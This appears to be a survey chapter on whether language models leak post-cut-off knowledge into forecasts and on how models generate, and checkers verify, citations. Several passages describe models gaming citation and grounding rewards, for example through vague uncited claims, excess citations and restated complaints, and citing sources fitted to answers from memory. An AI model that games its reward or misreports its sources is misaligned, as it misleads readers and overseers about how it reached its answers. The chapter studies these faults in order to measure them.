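### Telling a model to forget

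The easiest way to try to stop a model from using later knowledge is an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with such instructions. When asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5 percent of the time. They succeeded only 19.2 percent of the time when the later event was only a cause of the thing in question. For example, a model with a 2018 cut-off should say that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2020, because it isn't supposed to know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021.

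These tests count a changed answer as success, so a model can pass by answering as instructed while its memory of later events stays intact. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether that memory still improves forecasts. It gave nine models 201 Metaculus questions that resolved before any of the models' training ended, and about 275 that resolved after all the models' training had ended. With no instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. Telling them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 closed 48 percent of that gap. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

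Asking for written reasoning did not solve the problem, and the reasoning was a poor guide to whether a model had used later information. Three models trained specifically to reason wrote explanations with no visible trace of later events 98.8 percent of the time, yet their remaining gap was 0.097 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.067 for the other six models. Methods that check the explanation are therefore limited too. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a forecast's reasoning into claims, dating each one and building the forecast only from those that predate the cut-off. The model's memory of later events could still influence which true, early claims it includes.

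Some of the 52 percent gap that Li and colleagues found could come from outdated knowledge rather than leakage. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). But people keep up with the news, while a model's background knowledge becomes outdated after training ends. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after training, and four still did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061. Li and colleagues' better evidence for leakage is that scores worsened abruptly at each model's own cut-off, in different quarters for different models, whereas outdated knowledge should worsen scores gradually.

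Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cut-off in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the basic instruction lowered it to 25.1 percent, possibly because the model brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. The absolute rates depend a lot on the choice of questions. With the same basic instruction, and by the looser measure of counting any changed answer, GPT-4o succeeded 14 percent of the time in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and 57 percent in the Asai and Lin paper.

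### Models trained only on earlier text

Training a model only on text from before the cut-off date prevents it from recalling later information. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models each trained only on text available by a certain date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models from scratch, with a cut-off in each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them, for the same reason that frozen collections use that date. The example questions and answers that teach a model to follow instructions can also leak later information, because people or current models usually write them. Yan and colleagues therefore built theirs from each year's own documents, adding only basic connectives.

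The models rated 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean test, each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before. In the biased test, the 2024 model rated them all. Trading on the clean ratings gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the biased ratings. The 2024 model's extra information helped where the two ratings differed, and one standard deviation of difference was associated with 26.4 basis points (0.264 percent) of next-day return. The 2024 model also did slightly better than the earlier ones on general language tests, so a little of its advantage may come from better reading.

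*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that inaccurate publication dates may have let later text into ChronoGPT's training data. It checks for this by asking for the winners of presidential elections held after the cut-off, and the model with a 1999 cut-off never answered correctly.

The models' small size is a bigger limitation. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest date-limited model listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) has about 7 billion, with training data that ends before 1913. These models can classify a headline, but they can't replace a current leading model on a hard forecasting question.

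Models trained only on text from before a cut-off date are also useful as a baseline for detecting memory in other models. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent. The score was how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. A ChronoGPT model trained on no text from after 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably through some general association with dates. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove memory. Six of seven modern models still clearly beat ChronoGPT models that couldn't have known the answers.

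Arunkumar and colleagues could not tell whether this memory improved actual forecasts. They had the models read central bank statements as part of a forecast of economic growth. Models with later knowledge appeared to reduce the forecast error by a few percent, but with only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 8.8 percent.

### Questions about events after training

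The remaining option is to use a current model but ask only about events after its training. Developers state when a model's knowledge ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are not guarantees. When they told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its system prompt, but using it leaves fewer questions to ask, and there may be almost none for a new model.

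The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Given that the answer is already settled, the model can infer that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set and 10 percent in another. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

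Zhang and Stadie offer a way to audit a model for leakage when some questions fall before its cut-off. They check whether its performance drops suddenly at the cut-off, relative to forecasts that can't contain leaked information. GPT-5.5 had a relative drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, though only 60 questions fell before that date. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five other models, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

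Collecting forecasts before the outcome exists avoids the problem of remembered outcomes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by asking models for economic statistics before their release. This doesn't help with a decision from years ago, because a current model's training data may well include how it turned out. For a recent private incident like the web shop's, supplying only the records as they stood at 12:40 is enough to enforce the cut-off. Training data about similar faults elsewhere does no harm, since the engineer could also have known about them at 12:40.

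## Getting the model to cite its sources

A citation after each statement lets a reader check that statement against one record instead of all six. The model can write the citations along with the answer, or it can select its evidence first and then write only from that. A separate step can also look for sources after the answer is finished.

### Three ways to obtain citations

Writing the answer and the citations together takes a single request. A program numbers the documents, and the prompt tells the model to put the number of the supporting document after each statement. Asked about the web shop, a model might write:

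> Orders became slow at 12:17 because the 11:58 change had filled the cache server's memory (R6).

R6 reports the test that reproduced the slowdown, so it supports the cause. A reader also needs R3 to check the time, but the sentence doesn't cite it.

Selecting first takes at least two passes. The model picks out the passages that bear on the question, then writes each sentence from those passages alone. With R3 and R6 selected, it might write:

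> Order response times tripled at 12:17 (R3), and in a replay test the 11:58 change filled the memory and slowed orders (R6).

Each half of the sentence has a source because the model chose the source before writing. The weak point is the first pass, because any record the model overlooks there can't appear in the answer.

In the third way, a program splits a finished answer into statements and searches the documents for the best match to each. The search can use a second language model or a much cheaper retrieval program. Suppose the finished statement is that a change to the cache's memory limit slowed the orders. A program that simply counts shared words would produce:

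> A change to the cache's memory limit slowed the orders (R1).

R1 records the change in almost the same words, but it contains nothing about orders. The citation should have been R6.

| When the source is chosen | Cost | Typical gap | Could the citation be fitted to an answer from memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | one pass | omits documents that supplied an intermediate step | Yes, and the output looks the same |
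| Before the answer | several passes | loses whatever the selection missed | Less easily, though a model can select passages that match what it remembers |
| After the answer | low with a retrieval program, higher with a second model | prefers similar wording to real support | Always, since the search plays no part in writing the answer |

Selecting first can do badly in practice, even though it looks safest in theory. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared many citation methods on one small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using three question sets known together as ALCE. A select-first method averaged 23.6 out of 100 for citation quality and 10.9 for correct answers, while a plain instruction to cite averaged 35.3 and 22.1. A large model could well do better, since a small one may handle the extra planning poorly. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing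 method.

### Documents, passages and exact quotations

A citation can point to a document, to a passage in it, or to an exact span of words. Each incident record is one line, so naming the record is enough. If a citation names only a long technical manual, the reader still has to find the passage that supports the claim.

A program can also check an exact quotation without any judgement, by searching the named document for the quoted words after evening out differences in spacing and line breaks. If it can't find them, the quotation is wrong. A match shows only that the words are in the document. For example, the quotation "the save is to blame" passes this check against the engineer's message in R5, although the save didn't cause the slowdown.

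Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. Their system, FullCite, has three versions:

- *Instruction only.* The prompt asks for exact quotations, and nothing enforces them.
- *Restricted wording.* A program limits which word the model may write next. Inside a quotation, the model can only continue a string of words that exists in the document. If it gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times.
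- *Repaired quotations.* The model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly off, a program replaces it with the most similar passage in the document that the model named.

The repair uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Yeginbergen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. Suppose R4 reads "A background save starts on the cache server" and the model quotes it with "stops" in place of "starts". The two versions share seven of nine words, or 0.78, so the program restores the right wording. But the model's claim before the quotation may still be that the save stopped at 12:20. A repaired quotation matches the source but may contradict the claim it follows, so it makes sense to check that claim again.

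The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, scored from 0 to 100 on how well they agree with the documents and passages marked as correct. ASQA has general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and ExpertQA questions from 32 fields. In the last row, another small model, Gemma-3-12B, wrote the answers, and a retrieval program then looked for sources.

| Version | ASQA documents | ASQA passages | BioASQ documents | BioASQ passages | ExpertQA documents | ExpertQA passages |
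|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Restricted wording | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Repaired quotations | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Search after the answer | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

In every row, finding the right document is easier than finding the right passage. Scores on ASQA are high partly because its questions come with only 1.6 documents on average. Enforcing the format helped Qwen find passages on all three datasets, but with Gemma, repair lowered the BioASQ passage score from 28.8 to 20.9.

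The passage scores probably understate the quality of the citations. A document may support a claim in several passages, and a model gets little credit for quoting one that nobody marked. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the quotations supported their claims, all three versions of FullCite scored well.

Other faults are harder to excuse. On BioASQ, 81.8 percent of citations went to the first two of five documents. When only instructed to cite, the models often answered yes-or-no questions without citing anything. But enforcing citations led to refusals on ASQA, where the model failed all its attempts about 40 percent of the time.

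### A citation feature from one provider

Anthropic's *Citations*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a feature that returns quotations with their locations. A developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. For lists or transcripts, the developer can supply the text in blocks, which the service does not split further.

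The model writes its citations in a standard format, and the service turns each one into quoted text and a location. The location is a range of characters in plain text, a page in a PDF or a block number in custom content. In one example, the answer "blue" comes with the quotation "The sky is blue." and the character positions 20 to 36. The quotations don't count as output tokens, so they cost less than quotations the model writes itself.

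Anthropic says its citation feature never points to a document or location that the developer didn't supply. This rules out invented sources, but the model can still pick a sentence that doesn't support the claim. Anthropic also reports better recall and precision (roughly, more complete and more relevant citations) than with prompts alone, though this is the company's account of its own product.

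Anthropic warns that if a prompt demands only JSON, a common format for structured data, the request will succeed but may return few or no citations. It suggests asking for one line per field instead. Even then, the service doesn't guarantee that every field has a value and a citation, so the developer's program has to check.

For the incident, a developer could supply the records as six blocks, so that each citation leads to exactly one block. The record times should go inside the blocks, because the model can't cite anything from the separate field the service provides for background information about a document.

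### Right answers with incomplete citations

A model can answer correctly but leave out one of its sources, as in the question about the coup in Kinshasa. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure, and they built a test set, CITECONTROL, to find out when it happens. It is harder to notice than an answer with no citations.

Each question comes with about 20 documents, a known answer and a known set of documents that a reader needs to verify it. Buchmann and Gurevych can therefore score citations without a model judge, which they consider too unreliable for complicated cases. They vary the relation between answer and evidence in two ways:

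- *Reasoning type.* One document may be enough (*single*), the reader may have to follow a chain from one document to the next (*multi-hop*), or the reader may have to combine facts into a new one, such as the time between two events (*intersection*).
- *Overtness.* The answer may appear word for word in the document (*explicit*) or not (*implicit*).

| Question set | Documents needed | Does the answer appear word for word? |
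|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | one | yes |
| BoolQ-M | one | no, the answer is "yes" or "no" |
| MuSiQue | a chain of two to four | only in the last document |
| NeoQA | two, in a chain or combined | in the last document of a chain, but not for time spans |

BoolQ-M replaces real names with invented ones, so that models can't rely on memory.

The main measure is *filtered recall*. Buchmann and Gurevych first discard every wrong answer. For each remaining answer, they calculate the share of the needed documents that the model cited. If an answer needs two documents, they count only the first three citations, and in general one more than the number needed, so that a model can't score well by citing everything. A right answer about the coup that cites the news report but not the document about the capital scores 50 percent.

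They tested 18 models, including these:

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| Dragon, a retrieval program | 99.4% | 100% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

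Where one document is enough, models with at least 3 billion parameters cite it almost every time. Chains are much harder. GPT-5.2 answered 68.6 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly, but about three in ten of those correct answers lacked at least one needed document. (Dragon had an advantage, because its search included the correct answer.)

Filtering out wrong answers matters most for the harder questions. Qwen3-32B scored 62.5 percent on MuSiQue with wrong answers included and 76.1 percent without them, so the unfiltered score counts many answer errors as citation errors.

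Most incomplete citations on MuSiQue leave out needed documents. In those cases, GPT-5.2 cited one document too few on average, and 89 percent of the documents it did cite were right. Models usually cite the document that contains the words of the answer and omit the documents needed for the earlier reasoning steps.

An implicit answer doesn't by itself make models cite poorly, as the results on BoolQ-M show. On NeoQA, most models even cited better for time spans, where neither document contains the answer, than for chains, where one does. Buchmann and Gurevych suspect that when one document states the answer outright, models tend to cite it over the other.

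On MuSiQue, models cited better when they already knew the answer, although the researchers had expected them to cite worse. On the other two datasets checked, the effect differed between models. Knowing an answer may make it easier for a model to recognise the documents that match it. If so, a complete set of citations is weak evidence that the model took its answer from those documents.

### Filling the gaps

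Asking a second model to find the missing citations would work but cost more. Buchmann and Gurevych tried a cheaper remedy called CITENTION, which gives each document a score based on three kinds of signal:

1. the probability that the model gives to citing the document;
2. the attention that links the words of the answer to the document;
3. how well the document matches the question and answer in a retrieval program.

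They add these up, with weights learned from training examples, and cite the documents with the highest totals. The table compares this method with the models' own citations on CITECONTROL and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles. The QASPER figures are the share of answers that an automatic checker judged to be supported.

| Model | CITECONTROL, own citations | CITECONTROL, combined | QASPER, own citations | QASPER, combined |
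|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 87.1% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 91.7% | 46.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9% | 90.9% | 46.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1% | 87.4% | 54.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 92.8% | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 93.8% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The weakest models gained most, and Qwen3-32B gained nothing on QASPER. The signals complement each other. Attention is good at finding the document that contains the answer, while retrieval does better on earlier links in a chain because it also uses the question. Attention alone can fail badly. The simplest version, which averages all of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, scored 15.0 percent on BoolQ-M, compared with 99.9 percent for the model's own citations.

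Some of the gain on CITECONTROL comes from citing more documents. The combined method always cites as many as it is allowed, and that limit depends on how many the answer needs, information that wouldn't be available in practice. The models alone chose how many to cite, and recall doesn't penalise extra documents. Still, most of the 20 documents are irrelevant, so finding the missing one is a real improvement.

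CITENTION also partly fits citations after the answer is written. Retrieval finds documents that match the answer, whether or not they influenced it. One of the attention methods comes closer to measuring influence, because its training rewards scores that predict how much the answer's probability changes when a document is removed. Attention values are only available to someone who can run the model, so this method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-5.2.

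### Training with a reward

Someone who can train the model can reward it for sticking to the evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, did this for heart diagnoses. The model read a patient's hospital record and gave five ranked diagnoses, each with its reasoning. The total reward was

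*r* = format + correctness + 2 × grounding,

where each part lies between 0 and 1.

*Format* is 1 if a program can read the answer and 0 if it can't. *Correctness* is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match one of the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Grounding* takes more work. An entailment model compares the reasoning for each of the top three diagnoses with one section of the record at a time, always together with the main complaint and the history of the illness. For each section, it calculates

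*d* = probability that the text supports the reasoning − probability that the text contradicts it.

For each of the three diagnoses, the program keeps the *d* furthest from zero, positive or negative. It averages these three values to get *g*, then rescales *g* to between 0 and 1 using (*g* + 1)/2. The entailment model is *frozen*, meaning training never changes it.

An answer might have the right format and two correct diagnoses out of three. For each diagnosis, the physical exam gives a *d* of 0.8, the X-ray 0.1 and the heart tracing −0.3. The program keeps 0.8 and converts it to 0.9, so the reward is 1 + 0.67 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.47. A second answer gets all three diagnoses right, but the record contradicts its reasoning, with a *g* of −0.6. This converts to 0.2, so the reward is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4. Training compares eight answers at a time and makes the model more likely to produce answers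 like those that score above the group's average, so here it would favour the first answer.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8 to 61.6 percent, and the share that were wrong with contradicted reasoning fell from 11.6 to 2.4 percent. The diagnostic accuracy score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, but not because of the grounding reward, since accuracy reached 57.5 without it. The average grounding score was 77.0 with the reward and 56.4 without it. The Gemma models gained less. On bar exam questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that were supported rose from 32.8 to 67.6 percent, though the test had only 173 questions.

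A model could raise its grounding score without using the evidence any better. Every comparison includes the patient's main complaint, so restating it ("the patient is short of breath") may score well even if it does little to justify the diagnosis. The program also keeps only the strongest result, so agreement with one section can hide a weaker contradiction in another. And a model can still diagnose from memory and add fitting reasons afterwards.

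Tamo and colleagues tested for one of these problems, overfitting to the scorer, by grading the answers again with a different entailment model. Across five models, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5.3 to 29.8 percentage points with the original scorer and by 1.0 to 16.0 points with the second. They attribute the difference to the second scorer's lack of medical training. That may be right, but the smaller figures are the safer estimate, and some of the tricks that raise scores with one entailment model could also work with another.

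Unlike EvidenceRL, which rewards the reasoning, *DR Tulu* (2025) scores the citations in the research reports it trains models to write. It splits a report into claims and checks what share of the cited sources exist. A model judge gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one, so a model might learn to write vague claims that need no source.

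The judge's instructions can also let unsupported details through. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, and its judge may call a statement fully supported if the source contains most of its information. Under the stricter rule of Rashkin and colleagues, a statement fails if any detail is unsupported. Models can also add excess citations, which raises the chance that some will count, so *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source.

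### Markers that carry the document's content

C2-Cite changes how the model represents a citation. An ordinary model represents the number 4 in a citation in much the same way whatever document 4 contains. Yu and colleagues replace the number with a special marker whose internal representation is the average of the representations of all the words in the document. When the model is about to cite, it compares what it has just written with these markers and picks the closest. Training also increases the model's attention to earlier citations as it writes later words.

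On the ALCE questions, the best version averaged 53.2 for citation quality, compared with 50.3 for the strongest earlier method. Its average for correct answers was 24.3, compared with 20.7. When Yu and colleagues took the document's content out of the markers, citation quality on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8. The method requires retraining, and they tested it only on the small Llama 3 model.

They also found that ordinary training on answers with citations made a model's answers less correct than training on the same answers without citations. Yeginbergen and colleagues required citations without training the models and got mixed results. Short factual answers on BioASQ came closer to the reference answers, but on ExpertQA the version with restricted wording did worse on yes-or-no questions than the same models without citations.

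## Checking whether citations support the claims and were used

Anyone who has the documents can read them to check whether they support the claims. Testing whether the model used a source takes more work, so it makes sense to check support first, and many citations fail that check.

### How to check support

The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and note which citations belong to each.
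2. Fetch the passage behind every citation.
3. Have an entailment model or a model judge decide whether the cited passages support the claim.
4. Have people check a sample of these decisions.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, do the first step with a program that reads a report's formatting and splits the text into sentences. The program doesn't use a language model, so it takes little compute and always gives the same result. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. Models often cite this way, but the rule can also link a source to a sentence the citation wasn't meant to cover.

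Fetching a cited source is easy when the user supplied the documents, but a web page may have moved, changed or gone behind a paywall since the model read it.

For the third step, an entailment model takes less compute to run than a model judge, but a model judge can follow written rules, such as allowing a reader to subtract one time from another. With either method, someone has to decide how to treat doubtful cases. Onweller and colleagues count a citation as failed if the source contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

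### Citation recall and precision

ALCE, the group of question sets used to compare citation methods, also supplied two measures that later tests have kept. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines them as follows.

A claim's *citation recall* is 1 if the claim has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is the average over its claims.

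*Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- its passage alone does not support the claim;
- the claim's other citations still support it without that passage.

ALCE treats each sentence as a claim and uses an entailment model to judge whether the cited sources support it. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

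Suppose a model gives this answer about the web shop:

| Claim | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment at 11:58 lowered the cache's memory limit. | R1 | no | 0 of 1 |
| The cache server raised a memory alarm two minutes before orders slowed. | R2, R3 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| Order response times tripled at 12:17. | R3 | yes | 1 of 1 |
| An engineer blamed the background save. | R5 | yes | 1 of 1 |
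| The background save caused the slowdown. | R5 | no | 0 of 1 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations contribute to supported claims, so precision is 0.67.

The first claim fails because R1 records a change to the limit but not its direction. R1 still supports most of the sentence, but the measures don't count partial support. For the second claim, a reader needs both records to work out the two minutes, so neither is irrelevant.

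R5 supports the fourth claim but not the fifth. The engineer's message gives an opinion and reports no test, so a careful reader of that message alone would accept only that an engineer blamed the save, not that the save was to blame. Both claims would pass the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. An automatic checker may also accept both, since their wording is so close to the message's. Its instructions should require a claim that rests on someone's opinion to present it as an opinion. This requirement still wouldn't catch a formal report that made the same mistake.

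The precision rule can reject a useful citation when one source supports the whole claim and another supports only part of it. If the model writes that the 11:58 change slowed the orders and cites R1 and R6, R6 is enough on its own. R1 shows only that the change happened, so the rule counts it as irrelevant, although an investigator would want the original log. The rule accepts both sources when each supports the whole claim. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed this because human writers often cite several sources for an important point.

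The automatic decisions agreed with human raters 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. Neither score measures the quality of the answer. A system can score nearly perfectly on both by copying the first passage it finds and citing it, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency.

In 2023, even the best models' answers to a set of everyday "why" and "how" questions lacked complete citation support about half the time. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT scored 73.6 for citation recall and 72.5 for citation precision. When it answered from memory and a program then looked for a matching passage to cite, both scores fell to 26.7, but correctness fell only from 40.4 to 38.3.

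A developer can also use the check to choose between answers. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each of these questions and kept the one with the highest recall, recall rose to 84.8 and precision to 81.6. They used the same entailment model to choose and grade the answers, which would normally make the improvement suspect, but human raters also found the citations better.

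A system can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B scored 61.4 for recall and 58.1 for precision on ALCE. A much smaller model that added citations to the same answers afterwards scored 54.8 for recall and 65.9 for precision. It left more claims without full support but attached fewer useless citations. The combined F1 scores were almost identical, at 59.7 and 59.8, so reporting only F1 hides this difference.

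### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues applied their check to research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They tested 14 models and asked three things about each citation:

- Does the link open?
- Is the page about the same subject as the claim?
- Does the page support the specific facts?

A program answered the first question and a model judge the other two. The table shows eight of the models.

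| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

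Factual support ranged from 39 to 77 percent among the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three open models did worse overall and produced a report with valid citations for only 17 to 40 percent of the queries. A reader who clicks on a citation will almost always reach a page on the right subject, so it is easy to assume the page also contains the fact.

Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the number rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. (The paper's "42%" is the average of the two falls, in percentage points.) The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models become overloaded with information. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific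 claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The exact percentages call for some caution. The paper gives a total of 130 queries, but every success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down. The study also covers only agents that search the open web, which is a harder task than working from six short records supplied to the model.

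### Right answers with the wrong source

The problem remains when the supplied documents are long. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging about 41 pages. For every statement, a model had to give the page and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or image that supported it.

The main score counts a question as passed only if the answer and the citation both pass. The answer passes if a model judge gives it at least 4 points out of 5. The citation passes if the judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for how well it supports the answer, or if the boxes cover at least 60 percent of the crucial pieces of evidence. The first option allows a citation to pass when it points to good evidence that the test's designers had not marked.

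| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Questions with right answer and right source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was well ahead when the source also had to be correct. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as either but seldom cited the correct source.

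The first column averages partial marks and the second is a pass rate, so the gap between them is not an exact count of right answers with wrong sources. Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, 35 to 52 percent came from choosing a wrong page or a wrong element on the right page, and only 1 to 5 percent from a badly drawn box. The rest were wrong answers. Many models often fail to find the right page. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, the Gemini 3 models found it more than 87 percent of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B just under 58 percent.

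Models could have answered some questions correctly from memory. Ma and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents, but a stronger model may be able to answer some of the rest that way. They also used the same Qwen model as the judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'.

### How reliable the checkers are

These results all depend on automatic checkers, which tend to approve too many statements. *CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese-language test built from the output of a working retrieval system. Human annotators compared the system's statements with the cited documents and found that about 9 percent lacked full support. The test set contains 500 supported and 500 unsupported statements.

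| Checker | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 94.8% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 99.4% | 39.4% |

DeepSeek-v3 accepted three in five of the unsupported statements. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may be stricter. Training helped a lot, even with a small model. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o edit documents so that they no longer supported a statement, had people check the edits, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. The trained model judged 90.6 percent of the test set correctly, against 83.9 percent for GPT-4o. The test used the same kind of material as the training, so the trained model may do less well on other material.

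A lenient checker's effect on the measured support rate depends on how many citations are unsupported. If 90 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, a checker with GPT-4o's error rates misses about 26 of them and wrongly rejects about 35 supported ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so it reports 90 percent support when the true figure is 91. If 400 are unsupported, it misses 114 and wrongly rejects 23 supported ones, so it reports 69 percent support when the true figure is 60.

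People can correct for this if they sample the approved citations as well as the rejected ones. Suppose they read 100 of each in the second case and find 16 mistakes among the approved citations and 7 among the rejected ones. The corrected share of supported citations is

0.69 × (1 − 0.16) + 0.31 × 0.07 = 0.60.

Checking only the rejected citations would not correct the larger error. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions and used the results to adjust the judge. That is a reasonable effort, but even when people and the judge agree 90 percent of the time, a sample of 100 gives that agreement rate a margin of error of about six percentage points.

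### Citations fitted to an existing answer

A citation can pass all these checks even if the model never used the source. Wallat and colleagues introduced the term post-rationalization for this. They looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave the model real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages.

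Wallat and colleagues took one cited statement from each answer, usually a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin". They added it to the end of a different document, where it made no sense, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the added words.

The new answer contained the same statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases, so the researchers could compare the citations in those cases. If the fragment was in a random document, the model cited that document 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for documents it had considered relevant but not cited before, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else.

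In the abstract, Wallat and colleagues conclude from this that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, which goes too far. The figure measures how often planting a fragment in a document led the model to cite it, not how many ordinary citations the model had fitted to an answer from memory. The documents with the high rates were also on the right subject, so some may have given the answer a little support. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed that the extra words don't change how it arrives at the answer.

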